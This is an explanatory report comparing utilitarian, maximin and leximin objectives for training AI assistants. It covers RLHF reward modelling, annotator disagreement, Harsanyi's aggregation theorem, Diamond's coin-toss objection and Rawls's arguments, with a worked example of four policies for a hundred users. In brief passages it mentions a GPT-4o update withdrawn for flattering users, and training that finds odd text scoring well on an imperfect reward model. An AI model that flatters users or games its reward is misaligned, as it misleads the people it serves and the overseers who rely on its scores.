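# Should an AI assistant be trained for its worst-off users or for the total? Maximin, leximin and utilitarian objectives

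## One assistant, many users: the rules for combining their preferences

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text, which a developer has trained further to answer people's requests. Its many users disagree about whether answers should be short or thorough, for example, and whether it should answer questions about drugs or elections frankly or decline them. A developer who trains one model for all these people has to weigh their preferences against each other, even if nobody at the company writes the weights down.

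Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, offers several rules for this kind of weighing. Economists and philosophers have argued mostly about two of them, starting long before language models existed. The utilitarian rule, whose leading defenders included the economist John Harsanyi, favours the option that gives people the greatest total satisfaction. Maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, favours the option that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Machine-learning researchers have since turned both rules into objectives for training assistants.

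### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast amount of writing. At that stage it can continue a page convincingly, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to make its model GPT-3 follow instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts and trained the model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The reward model gives a single score to any answer to a prompt. Finally, OpenAI trained the first model to produce answers that score highly.

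Researchers call the model under training the *policy*. A policy $\pi$ assigns each prompt $x$ a probability distribution over possible answers $y$, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries.

The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

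$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. With a lead of 1 point the higher-scoring answer wins about 73 percent of comparisons, and with a lead of 3 points about 95 percent. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters until these predicted chances match people's recorded choices as closely as possible. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the quantity to minimise as

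$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum \log\left(1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer somebody chose, $y^-$ is the one they turned down, and the sum runs over all the comparisons. A pair adds a lot to the sum when the rejected answer has the higher score.

The policy then has to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers, and the second penalizes drift from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the one from the imitation step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because a reward model is approximate and reliable mainly for answers like the ones people compared. Without it, training tends to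 find strange text that scores well but that people don't like.

This objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This solution can turn a modest majority among labellers into a policy that gives the majority's answer almost every time. Suppose 60 percent of labellers prefer the fuller of two answers and 40 percent the shorter. The reward gap that fits these choices is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. If the reference model gave each answer half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy gives the fuller answer about 98 percent of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that when the objective weights reward heavily, even a small gap in score can shift a large amount of probability.

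The comparisons also give little information about how strong people's preferences are. If each labeller only picks the answer they like better, the gap of 0.41 is the same whether the minority finds the long answer slightly tiresome or can't use it at all. Some developers ask labellers how strong their preference is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early Anthropic project in which labellers marked their preference on an eight-step scale, but the training of the reward model still reduced each mark to a choice of one answer over the other.

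*ABC-Align* (2026) still describes a Bradley–Terry reward and a KL penalty as the standard method, alongside direct preference optimisation (DPO), which merges the reward model and the policy training into one step. It also describes how developers who lack enough human labels have a language model make the comparisons. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks and says that the later stages of training aim at the values in a written constitution. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the feedback behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other models. Training on a constitution still requires weighing preferences against each other, because someone has to choose its principles and decide what happens when two of them conflict.

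### What users disagree about

Developers have often treated disagreement among annotators as noise and kept only the majority's choice. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements in two large collections of comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators favoured different answers in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding ties and cases where all the preferences were slight. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why annotators disagreed.

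Length was the most common cause of disagreement, contributing to 38 percent of the coded MultiPref disputes and 44 percent of those from HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting contributed to 20 and 32 percent of disputes, respectively, and the right level of technical depth to 10 percent in each dataset. About a fifth of the disputes arose because the prompt had more than one reasonable reading. Annotators also disagreed about refusals, as when someone asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government and one model declined while the other complied enthusiastically. Mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or minded less, contributed to 14 and 24 percent, so part of the disagreement is about facts rather than taste.

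These annotators were judging answers to other people's questions, and someone who isn't buying a necklace can only guess how much detail a buyer would want. The figures therefore measure conflict among users only indirectly. They are good evidence about training, though, because Zhang and colleagues also examined how reward models handle such data. On pairs that split the annotators, standard reward models scored the favoured answer ahead by a margin similar to the one on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote.

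On contested subjects, users also differ in their values. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to a series of delicate prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. All the participants had to read English and OpenAI chose the prompts, so the 80 percent figure is probably a poor guide to agreement worldwide.

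Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In their example of a conflict, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about healing taking time. Within each country, people's choices varied widely between traditional and secular answers, and between those favouring personal autonomy and those favouring security. The researchers wrote the answers to bring out such differences, so the spread may be wider than in ordinary use, but this doesn't affect their finding about the models. The English answers of 21 leading models clustered at the secular, autonomy-minded end, covering only 41 percent of the participants' preferences. When a model produced four candidate answers to a prompt, usually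 none were traditional or security-minded. Labellers can't choose answers they aren't shown, so the data may not record the preferences of users who want those kinds of answers.

An assistant that knows who is asking can avoid some of these conflicts. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which two equally common types of user prefer opposite answers, and each user gets 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other. Any fixed mixture of the two answers yields an average of one half, while a policy that can tell the types apart yields 1. But a stranger's first message often gives no clue about what they would like, and the assistant still has to answer it. Other choices can't vary from user to user because they affect people outside the conversation. When OpenAI decided which of its participants' wishes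 to adopt, it considered whether looser rules might permit mass manipulation, and personal settings would not remove that risk.

So a single policy has to settle part of the conflict, and ordinary training does this without anyone deciding how. In this method, *pooled training*, the developer combines everyone's comparisons, fits one reward model to them, and trains the policy on its scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that when annotators disagree, fitting the reward model is already a way of combining preferences. A group that supplies 5 percent of the comparisons has roughly 5 percent of the influence on the fit, solely because of its share of the data.

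### The rules

Comparing ways of combining preferences requires a measure of how each person fares. *Utility* is a number for how well an outcome satisfies a person's preferences, and $u_i(\pi)$ is the utility that user $i$ gets from policy $\pi$. People dispute what this number should measure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flattering, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much reliance on short-term feedback. An answer that gets a thumbs-up today may serve the same person badly over a year, and utility could be defined by either the immediate approval or the longer-term effect. People also dispute whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. The definitions below take the numbers as given and comparable. Pooled training uses a reward score in place of utility, though the score isn't a utility in this sense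 because the reward model gives an answer the same score for every user.

With $n$ users, the *utilitarian rule* chooses the policy with the greatest sum of utilities:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(\pi)$$

When the number of users is fixed, maximizing the sum of their utilities also maximizes the average. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes the natural aim of preference training with varied users as learning a reward that adds up their utilities and raising its expected value. That reward is hard to learn from comparisons. Brodkey and colleagues note that people's choices between answers may not reveal the average utility of either answer, for much the same reason that the 60:40 split above doesn't show how much the 40 percent mind.

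*Maximin* looks only at the lowest utility:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{i} \; u_i(\pi)$$

The economist Amartya Sen (1974) stated the two rules for dividing a cake. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of individual welfares, and the Rawlsian rule maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off. A developer can rarely measure each user separately and will normally work with groups. If $U_g(\pi)$ is the average utility in group $g$ under policy $\pi$, a *worst-group objective* is $\max_\pi \min_g U_g(\pi)$. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this objective by fitting a separate reward model to each group and, at every training step, improving the policy for the group then doing worst, with the usual penalty for drift.

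Maximin has nothing to say about two policies whose lowest utilities are equal, however much they differ for everyone else. *Leximin* fills the gap. Arrange the utilities under each policy from lowest to highest, $u_{(1)} \le u_{(2)} \le \dots \le u_{(n)}$. Leximin ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$ if, at the first position $k$ where the two lists differ,

$$u_{(k)}(\pi) > u_{(k)}(\pi')$$

Leximin compares two policies by their worst-off users, then, if those tie, by their second worst-off, and so on up the list. It compares positions in the list, which different people may hold under the two policies.

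The *Pareto principle* is weaker than any of these rules and far less controversial. If a policy is better for someone and worse for no one, it is better:

$$u_i(\pi) \ge u_i(\pi') \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } u_i(\pi) > u_i(\pi') \text{ for some } i \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ is better than } \pi'$$

It is silent whenever one person gains and another loses, which covers most of the choices a developer faces.

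### Four policies for a hundred users

In this example, an assistant has 100 users, with 70 in group A, 20 in group B and 10 in group C. The groups might disagree about length, tone or refusals, but the arithmetic is the same in each case. The developer can train any of four policies. Everyone in a group gets the same utility from a given policy, so maximin gives the same result here whether it is applied to individuals or to groups.

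| Policy | Each user in A (70) | Each user in B (20) | Each user in C (10) | Total | Lowest | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 | 2 | 840 | 2 | 8 |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 4 | 650 | 4 | 3 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 4 | 490 | 4 | 1 |
| S | 3 | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule picks P. Going from P to Q would give each of the ten users in C two more points, 20 in all, and take three points from each of the seventy in A, 210 in all. This result depends largely on group size. If B stayed at 20 of the 100 users, C would need more than 48 for Q to have the higher total. Group size doesn't matter under maximin, so Q would still beat P if C were a single person.

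Maximin ranks Q and R equally because the lowest utility is 4 under both. This is odd, since all ninety users in A and B are better off under Q and nobody is worse off, which makes Q better by the Pareto principle. Leximin also ranks Q above R, because the ten lowest utilities are 4 under both policies, but the eleventh lowest is 6 under Q and 5 under R.

A developer who aimed only for equality, by minimising the gap between the best-off and worst-off users, would choose policy S, even though all hundred users would do better under either Q or R. Maximin never picks S when all four policies are available, though people sometimes confuse it with a rule that only minimises the gap. If only P and S are available, maximin and leximin both pick S, giving up 540 points of total utility so that ten people can have 3 instead of 2.

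The choice between training for P and training for Q is a small version of this report's question, and the table can't settle it. Much depends on whether treating users impartially means counting every gain equally or giving priority to those at the bottom, how large a loss to everyone else that priority could justify, and whether acting on it would make some people worse off without benefiting anyone. It is also disputed whether C's 2 and A's 10 belong on one scale when the training data consist of choices between answers, and whether C scores low because the developer neglected it or because its members want something unusually hard to provide. The remaining issues concern how developers train assistants in practice. A policy trained on a sum or a minimum may not be the one that the corresponding rule would choose, somebody has to decide who the groups are, and an assistant that adapts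 to each user might give all three groups more than Q does.

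## The case for maximising the total

Policy P leaves ten users at 2 because moving to Q would make seventy others lose more than the ten would gain. Utilitarians defended trade-offs like this for well over a century but said little about why one should add people's satisfactions rather than combine them in some other way. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on each person but never argued for summing, and that John Stuart Mill was even less explicit. Harsanyi offered two arguments for adding, in papers of 1953 and 1955. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, trace both to the idea of building a measure of social welfare from the decision theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed.

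### Utilities from gambles

That theory, expected utility theory, concerns choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theory makes four assumptions about a person's preferences:

- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers a first lottery to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third.
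- *Independence*: mixing the same chance of some third lottery into two others doesn't change which of the two the person prefers.
- *Continuity*: no outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it ruins a lottery.

Anyone whose preferences fit these assumptions acts as if they assign a utility to each outcome and maximise the expected value. We can infer these utilities from their choices between gambles. For example, we can assign 0 to the worst answer an assistant might produce and 1 to the best. If a user is indifferent between a middling answer for certain and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of the best answer and a 20 percent chance of the worst, the middling answer has utility 0.8. The zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but fixing them determines the rest of the scale.

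A trained policy is already a lottery in this sense, because it assigns a probability to every answer. For a given prompt, user $i$'s expected utility from it is

$$u_i(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, u_i(y)$$

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's first argument starts from what makes a judgement moral. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gives the example of a wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official. This is a personal preference. It would become a moral judgement if he chose between the two systems as though he had the same probability, $1/n$, of taking the place of each of the $n$ people in society. A rational person in this position maximises expected utility, which here is

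$$\frac{1}{n}u_1(\pi) + \frac{1}{n}u_2(\pi) + \dots + \frac{1}{n}u_n(\pi)$$

The expected utility of someone who is equally likely to be anyone in a society is the society's average utility. Someone choosing between P and Q with an equal chance of being each of the hundred users would expect 8.4 from P and 6.5 from Q, and would pick P despite a 10 percent chance of ending up at 2.

The imagined chooser takes on each person's tastes along with their circumstances. Harsanyi writes that one has to judge whether a diet rich in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory by whether they like fish. Similarly, a developer who enjoys long answers can't assess P by imagining how she herself would feel in group C's place.

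Harsanyi gives two reasons for the equal probabilities. One reason is that a person who knows nothing about where they will end up has no grounds to think any place likelier than another. Rawls, who used a similar imagined choice, refused to let the chooser rely on such probabilities. The other reason is the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight from the start. This principle avoids the dispute about ignorance but makes equal weights a premise of the argument. The imagined choice itself is also open to doubt, since a self-interested person's willingness to gamble may be a poor guide to what people owe one another. Harsanyi's second argument avoids this doubt because it doesn't rely on an imagined chooser.

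### The aggregation theorem

The 1955 theorem assumes that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the assumptions of expected utility theory, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. For an assistant, society's preferences are the developer's ranking of policies. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If society must also prefer any lottery that is better for someone and worse for no one (the Pareto principle applied to lotteries), all the weights are positive.

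Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people, Ann and Bob, that uses little more than a coin flip. Each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, and $W(a,b)$ is society's utility when Ann gets $a$ and Bob gets $b$, with $W(0,0)=0$.

Consider two lotteries decided by a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann $a$ and Bob $b$, and tails gives both of them 0. In the second, heads gives Ann $a$ and Bob 0, and tails gives Ann 0 and Bob $b$. Ann has an even chance of $a$ in both lotteries and Bob has an even chance of $b$, so neither minds which one they face. Society must therefore be indifferent as well:

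$$\tfrac12 W(a,b) + \tfrac12 W(0,0) = \tfrac12 W(a,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,b)$$

and so $W(a,b) = W(a,0) + W(0,b)$.

Now hold Bob at 0. By the way the scale works, Ann is indifferent between $a$ for certain and a lottery that gives her 1 with probability $a$ and 0 otherwise. Bob gets 0 whatever happens. Society is again indifferent, so $W(a,0) = a\,W(1,0)$, and the same reasoning applies to Bob. Writing $w_A$ for $W(1,0)$ and $w_B$ for $W(0,1)$ gives

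$$W(a,b) = w_A\,a + w_B\,b$$

The coin step already excludes any concern for equality for its own sake. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the first lottery always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off and the second never does, yet the third premise requires society to be indifferent between them. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject this kind of premise.

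The theorem leaves the weights open. In the example of the hundred users, P has the higher total when everyone counts equally, but Q would win if each user in C had more than 10.5 times the weight of a user in A, and all three premises would still hold. Equal weights require a further assumption, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the Principle of Impartiality: as long as the levels of well-being in a society stay the same, it makes no moral difference which person has which level. Suppose Ann's scale and Bob's match, so that the same number stands for the same level of well-being on both. Swapping their levels must then leave society's utility unchanged:

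$$w_A\,a + w_B\,b = w_A\,b + w_B\,a$$

This holds for all $a$ and $b$ only if $w_A = w_B$. The principle makes sense only if one person's well-being can be compared with another's, which the theorem doesn't establish. Greaves accepts the criticism that without such a principle Harsanyi reached at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. In his example, as Epstein and Segal (1992) restate it in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, a government has one indivisible good and two identical people, and can either give the good to the first person or toss a coin for it. If it doesn't matter which person gets the good, independence implies that the two procedures are equally good, and both do give the same sum of expected utilities. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair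 chance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe a case in which many people would agree with him, where two patients need a single donated kidney equally and have waited equally long.

An assistant's policy faces a version of this choice whenever it samples an answer. Take Brodkey and colleagues' case of opposite tastes again (1 for the preferred answer, 0 for the other), with one user on each side. If the policy gives the first user's answer with probability $p$, then

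$$u_1 = p, \qquad u_2 = 1-p, \qquad u_1 + u_2 = 1$$

The sum is 1 for every $p$. The lower of the two expected utilities is 0 when the policy always gives the same answer and rises to one half at $p = 0.5$. A developer who cares only about the sum has no reason to prefer the even mixture. In actual training, the penalty for drift from the reference model would break the tie in that model's favour. If the reference model gave the first user's answer 90 percent of the time, the trained policy would do the same.

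Exact ties are rare, and any difference in numbers makes the sum less favourable to mixing. If 51 users want one answer and 49 want the other, the total is $51p + 49(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p=1$. Without the penalty, the 49 would therefore never get the answer they want.

Harsanyi had two replies to Diamond. If fairness calls for a coin toss, he argued, then after the coin has fallen the same reasoning calls for another toss, and nobody ever gets the good. Epstein and Segal answer that the loser has by then had a fair chance, so the two claims are no longer equal. Society can stick to the result, as long as the weight it gives each person depends on the chances that person has already had. They also work out what a ranking with a taste for fair lotteries could look like. One example, for two people, is

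$$W = \lambda\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2) + 2u_1u_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1$$

Giving the good to the first person scores $\lambda$, while the coin toss scores $(1+\lambda)/2$, which is higher when $\lambda < 1$. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula becomes the square of the ordinary sum, and the two options score the same.

Harsanyi's other reply was that accidents of birth and upbringing are already a lottery over who has which needs and talents, and he saw no reason why an official draw should be fairer. He imagined genetic engineers reshuffling everyone's genes at random, which few people would call an improvement. Epstein and Segal disagree with him only about whether some draw is better than none. They can agree with him about the genes, since a second draw may be pointless after a fair first one.

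Neither reply works well for an assistant. A policy already draws a new sample for every prompt, so endless tossing adds no work. And if birth and upbringing gave someone a minority taste, a policy that always serves the majority makes that person lose every time.

Another defence of the sum, which Bradley and Stefánsson trace to the philosopher John Broome, redescribes the outcomes. Going without a kidney after a fair draw is a different outcome from going without because an official picked the other patient, and may be less bad. If the users' utilities reflect that difference, the total is higher with the draw and no premise fails. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but doubt that it settles the matter, because someone still has to give the new descriptions without contradiction. They prefer to treat a chance as something people can value in itself, so that a 50% chance of a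 kidney can be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney.

When people use an assistant daily, mixing shares out actual good answers as well as chances of them. A user who puts 1,000 such prompts to an evenly mixed policy gets about 500 answers they like. The mixture also has the higher total if users tolerate an occasional poor answer but give up on an assistant that always fails them. It has a lower total if they find an assistant that switches style at random nearly useless. A developer could investigate how users react. Diamond's original problem remains for someone who asks only one important question.

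### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, raised a different objection. They were willing to grant that social utility is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the numbers revealed by choices between gambles. But utilitarianism is about the sum of welfare, and Harsanyi's premises don't show that these utilities are the same as welfare.

Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities sum to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other 0, total welfare is the same, but their utilities sum to about 3.2. A society that satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises therefore strictly prefers the equal outcome. The square root also makes each person cautious about risk, so they would take 5 units for certain over an even chance of 10 or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem's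 lasting result is that, given its premises and impartiality, the right attitude to inequality between people has to match the right attitude to risk within one life.

We can use this connection to work out how cautious about risk users would have to be for Q to win. If the numbers in the example of the hundred users measure welfare, P still wins with square-root utilities, by about 285 to 254. Q wins with the much more sharply curved utility $-1/w^2$, where $w$ is welfare. But a user with that utility would be extremely cautious, indifferent between about 2.8 units for certain and an even chance of 2 or 10. Sen and Weymark's objection therefore allows for giving priority to group C, but Q wins in this example only if utility is very sharply curved. The objective is also still a sum, although of adjusted welfare, and it never becomes exactly maximin.

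Harsanyi saw no gap between welfare and the utilities inferred from people's gambles, which he said measure the subjective importance people attach to things. Critics including Rawls held that these utilities record attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi called this a misinterpretation. On his account, someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 because they need the larger sum badly and would hardly miss the smaller one. Someone who would take serious personal and financial risks to get a university education shows how much it matters to them, and Harsanyi thought it right for a theory of justice to count that. When Sen suggested that welfare might be something else, Harsanyi replied that refusing to call these utilities welfare while still using them to evaluate policies was a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

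But need can't be the whole explanation. Two people may need the money equally but differ in their willingness to take risks, and Harsanyi's method would then record the money as more important to one than to the other. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk raise a related difficulty: given the theorem's premises and impartiality, everyone must have essentially the same utility for the same level of welfare, and therefore the same attitude to risking it. They find this implication incredible.

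Greaves defends Harsanyi on other grounds. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" was too imprecise to settle whether one gain was twice another. Harsanyi proposed a precise meaning and showed that utilitarianism is true under it, and she considers the rest of the dispute a matter of words. Other ways to fix a scale include asking how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, or counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that each method builds in its own assumptions, such as that well-being adds up over time. The issue is still open. Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, argues that natural assumptions about welfare lead to a measure different from von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and that this changes how Harsanyi's theorem should be understood.

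Greaves's argument leaves developers to decide whether a user's willingness to take risks for a better answer is a good reason to give that user more.

### What a developer would have to accept

The alignment paper *The Sign Estimator*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, uses Harsanyi's 1955 theorem to justify its target, the average utility of all users. Its appendix lists the theorem's premises, including that social preferences treat users symmetrically. The theorem does not establish whether ordinary training reaches that target.

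They concede in a footnote that their utilities concern definite outcomes, while Harsanyi's concern lotteries. This matters because his theorem justifies adding utilities derived from choices between gambles, whereas theirs are derived from how reliably a person picks one answer over another. Their model assumes the same amount of random noise in every user's judgements, so a user who always picks the shorter answer counts as having a large stake in brevity, even if the preference is trivial. A developer could get closer to Harsanyi's utilities by asking people whether they would prefer an adequate answer for certain or an even chance of an excellent answer or a useless one.

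The premise about unanimity is demanding too. If every user prefers a policy that flatters them, the developer must rank it higher, because only the users' own rankings count under the premise. Greaves cites an argument that people have the final say on their tastes, but that their factual beliefs deserve less deference. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that what is good for a person depends on well-informed preferences. Using those would deal with flattery, but labellers' quick comparisons are weaker evidence of well-informed preferences than of actual ones. "Everyone" must also include people who never use the assistant, such as the targets of a fraudulent email it helps to write.

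The usual training objective, taken as the developer's own ranking of policies, already departs from expected utility theory. It penalises a policy for moving away from the reference model, and the penalty grows more than proportionally with the distance. When two different policies tie on the whole objective, a mixture of them therefore scores higher than either, but the independence axiom requires the mixture to tie with them. Developers can still hold that the sum is the goal and that the penalty is only a precaution against an unreliable reward model.

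A developer who prefers maximin has to give up one of the premises, and which one depends on when the rule is applied. Raising the lowest expected utility, as a worst-group objective does, violates independence, because it strictly favours the even mixture in the case of the two users. The developer could instead take the utility of the worst-off person in each final outcome and average over the outcomes. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, defends judging by final outcomes against Diamond and derives a maximin rule of this type among others. Such a rule satisfies independence but can go against everyone's wishes. The coin toss scores 0 because one of the two users always loses it, so a bland answer worth 0.4 to each scores higher. Yet both users would rather have the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each.

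## The case for putting the worst-off first

The best-known reasons for preferring maximin, despite Harsanyi's theorem, come from Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) set out to replace utilitarianism with an equally systematic theory. His principles apply to a society's *basic structure*, its main political and economic institutions taken together. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the vote. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, a condition called the difference principle. Economists usually study the difference principle as maximin or leximin over utilities, although Rawls measured advantage by things like income and opportunity rather than satisfaction.

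### Choosing without knowing one's place

Rawls imagines people choosing principles together in an *original position*, behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, religion, tastes or attitude to risk, or what their society is like. Since nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage, Rawls holds that whatever they would agree on is fair.

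Harsanyi's imagined chooser is also ignorant, but assigns an equal probability to being each person. Rawls gives the parties no probabilities at all, and suggests that they can organise their thinking by the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, which picks the option with the best worst outcome. Rawls illustrates the rule with three decisions and three possible circumstances (gains and losses in hundreds of dollars):

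| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects the third decision because it gains at least $500 whatever happens. Someone who thought the three circumstances equally likely would also choose it, since the average gains are about $433, $433 and $633. The table therefore doesn't distinguish the two rules. If the second decision's $1,400 gain were $2,400, equal probabilities would favour the second decision, but maximin would still favour the third.

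Rawls thought the rule reasonable only in unusual situations, which he described by three conditions borrowed from the economist William Fellner:

- The chooser has no reliable basis for estimating how likely the circumstances are.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls argued that the original position meets all three conditions. The veil of ignorance removes the evidence for probabilities, his two principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, and the utilitarian rule might permit something intolerable. *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls 2001) gives a less extreme example than slavery, in which a large majority would benefit from limiting the political and religious freedom of a small, weak minority. A person behind the veil might belong to that minority. Rawls thought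 that anyone willing to gamble with religious liberty had failed to understand what religious conviction is. By then he relied mainly on the second and third conditions and gave the first a "relatively minor role".

But this is an argument for the basic liberties. In the later book, Rawls separates it from the case for the difference principle by making two comparisons. The first is between his principles and average utility as the only principle of justice. The second assumes that everyone already has equal liberties and fair opportunity, and compares the difference principle with *restricted utility*, which maximises average utility while guaranteeing a social minimum. Neither option in the second comparison allows the catastrophes that the parties feared in the first, so the third condition no longer holds, and Rawls does not use the maximin rule there. He says that maximin reasoning gives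 the difference principle little support. In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he calls the case for the difference principle "less evident" than the case for the liberties, and unlikely ever to be as strong.

A worst-group objective for an assistant is much more like Rawls's difference principle than like a list of liberties. So a developer who defends it by imagining someone behind the veil of ignorance who fears ending up worst off is using an argument that Rawls himself didn't rely on to defend the difference principle.

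### Reasons that don't depend on attitudes to risk

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) told economists that maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the first were completely independent of the second. Both raise the lowest number on a list, but the standard of equity applies to a list of people and says how institutions should treat them, while the rule for uncertainty applies to a list of circumstances that one person might face. Someone can think it foolish to plan their own life around the worst case and still think that institutions should favour the worst-off. In 2001, Rawls allowed that Arrow and Harsanyi had "not unreasonably" taken him to rely on a great aversion to uncertainty, which he agreed would be a very weak argument. He said that his first book should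 have explained the difference.

His main replacement is an argument from *reciprocity*. People who regard one another as equals have no reason to start from anything other than equal shares. They would accept an inequality that makes everyone better off, but not further gains for the better-off that leave the worse-off with less. In the example of the hundred users, policy S gives everyone 3. Moving to Q benefits everyone, raising group A to 7, B to 6 and C to 4. Moving from Q to P gives each user in A three more points but takes two from each user in C. The difference principle therefore selects Q, while the utilitarian rule selects P, which leaves C with less than it had under S.

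Rawls admits that he hasn't shown that his condition of reciprocity is the only reasonable one. A weaker condition might require only that everyone do better than under equal shares. If the developer could also train a policy giving A 9, B 6 and C 3.5, that policy would meet the weaker condition and have a total of 785, compared with 650 for Q. The appeal of mutual benefit explains why P might be unfair to C, but showing that C's share must be as large as possible takes a further argument.

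Part of Rawls's argument rests on what he calls the *strains of commitment*. The parties are making a permanent agreement, and they can't make it in good faith unless they expect to keep it even if they end up worst-off. Rawls thought it an "extreme demand" to ask people to accept worse prospects for their whole lives because others gain more. Restricted utility makes this demand less severe, since its social minimum covers essential needs. Rawls grants that such a minimum would keep the least advantaged from bitterness and revolt, but he thinks they might still withdraw from public life, feeling that its principles had nothing to do with them. He thinks only a minimum derived from reciprocity would prevent this, though he concedes that the two minimums may not be far apart in practice.

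The closely related argument from *stability* is that a society lasts more easily if its principles depend on motives that people reliably have. Rawls thinks people are readier to return a benefit than to sacrifice themselves out of sympathy with strangers, so utilitarian institutions would be more demanding for the worse-off than the difference principle is for the better-off. But the better-off can lose more points. Choosing Q over P leaves each user in A three points worse off, while choosing P over Q leaves each user in C two points worse off. The demand on C is greater only if a loss matters more when it falls on someone who already has less, which is close to what the argument is supposed to prove.

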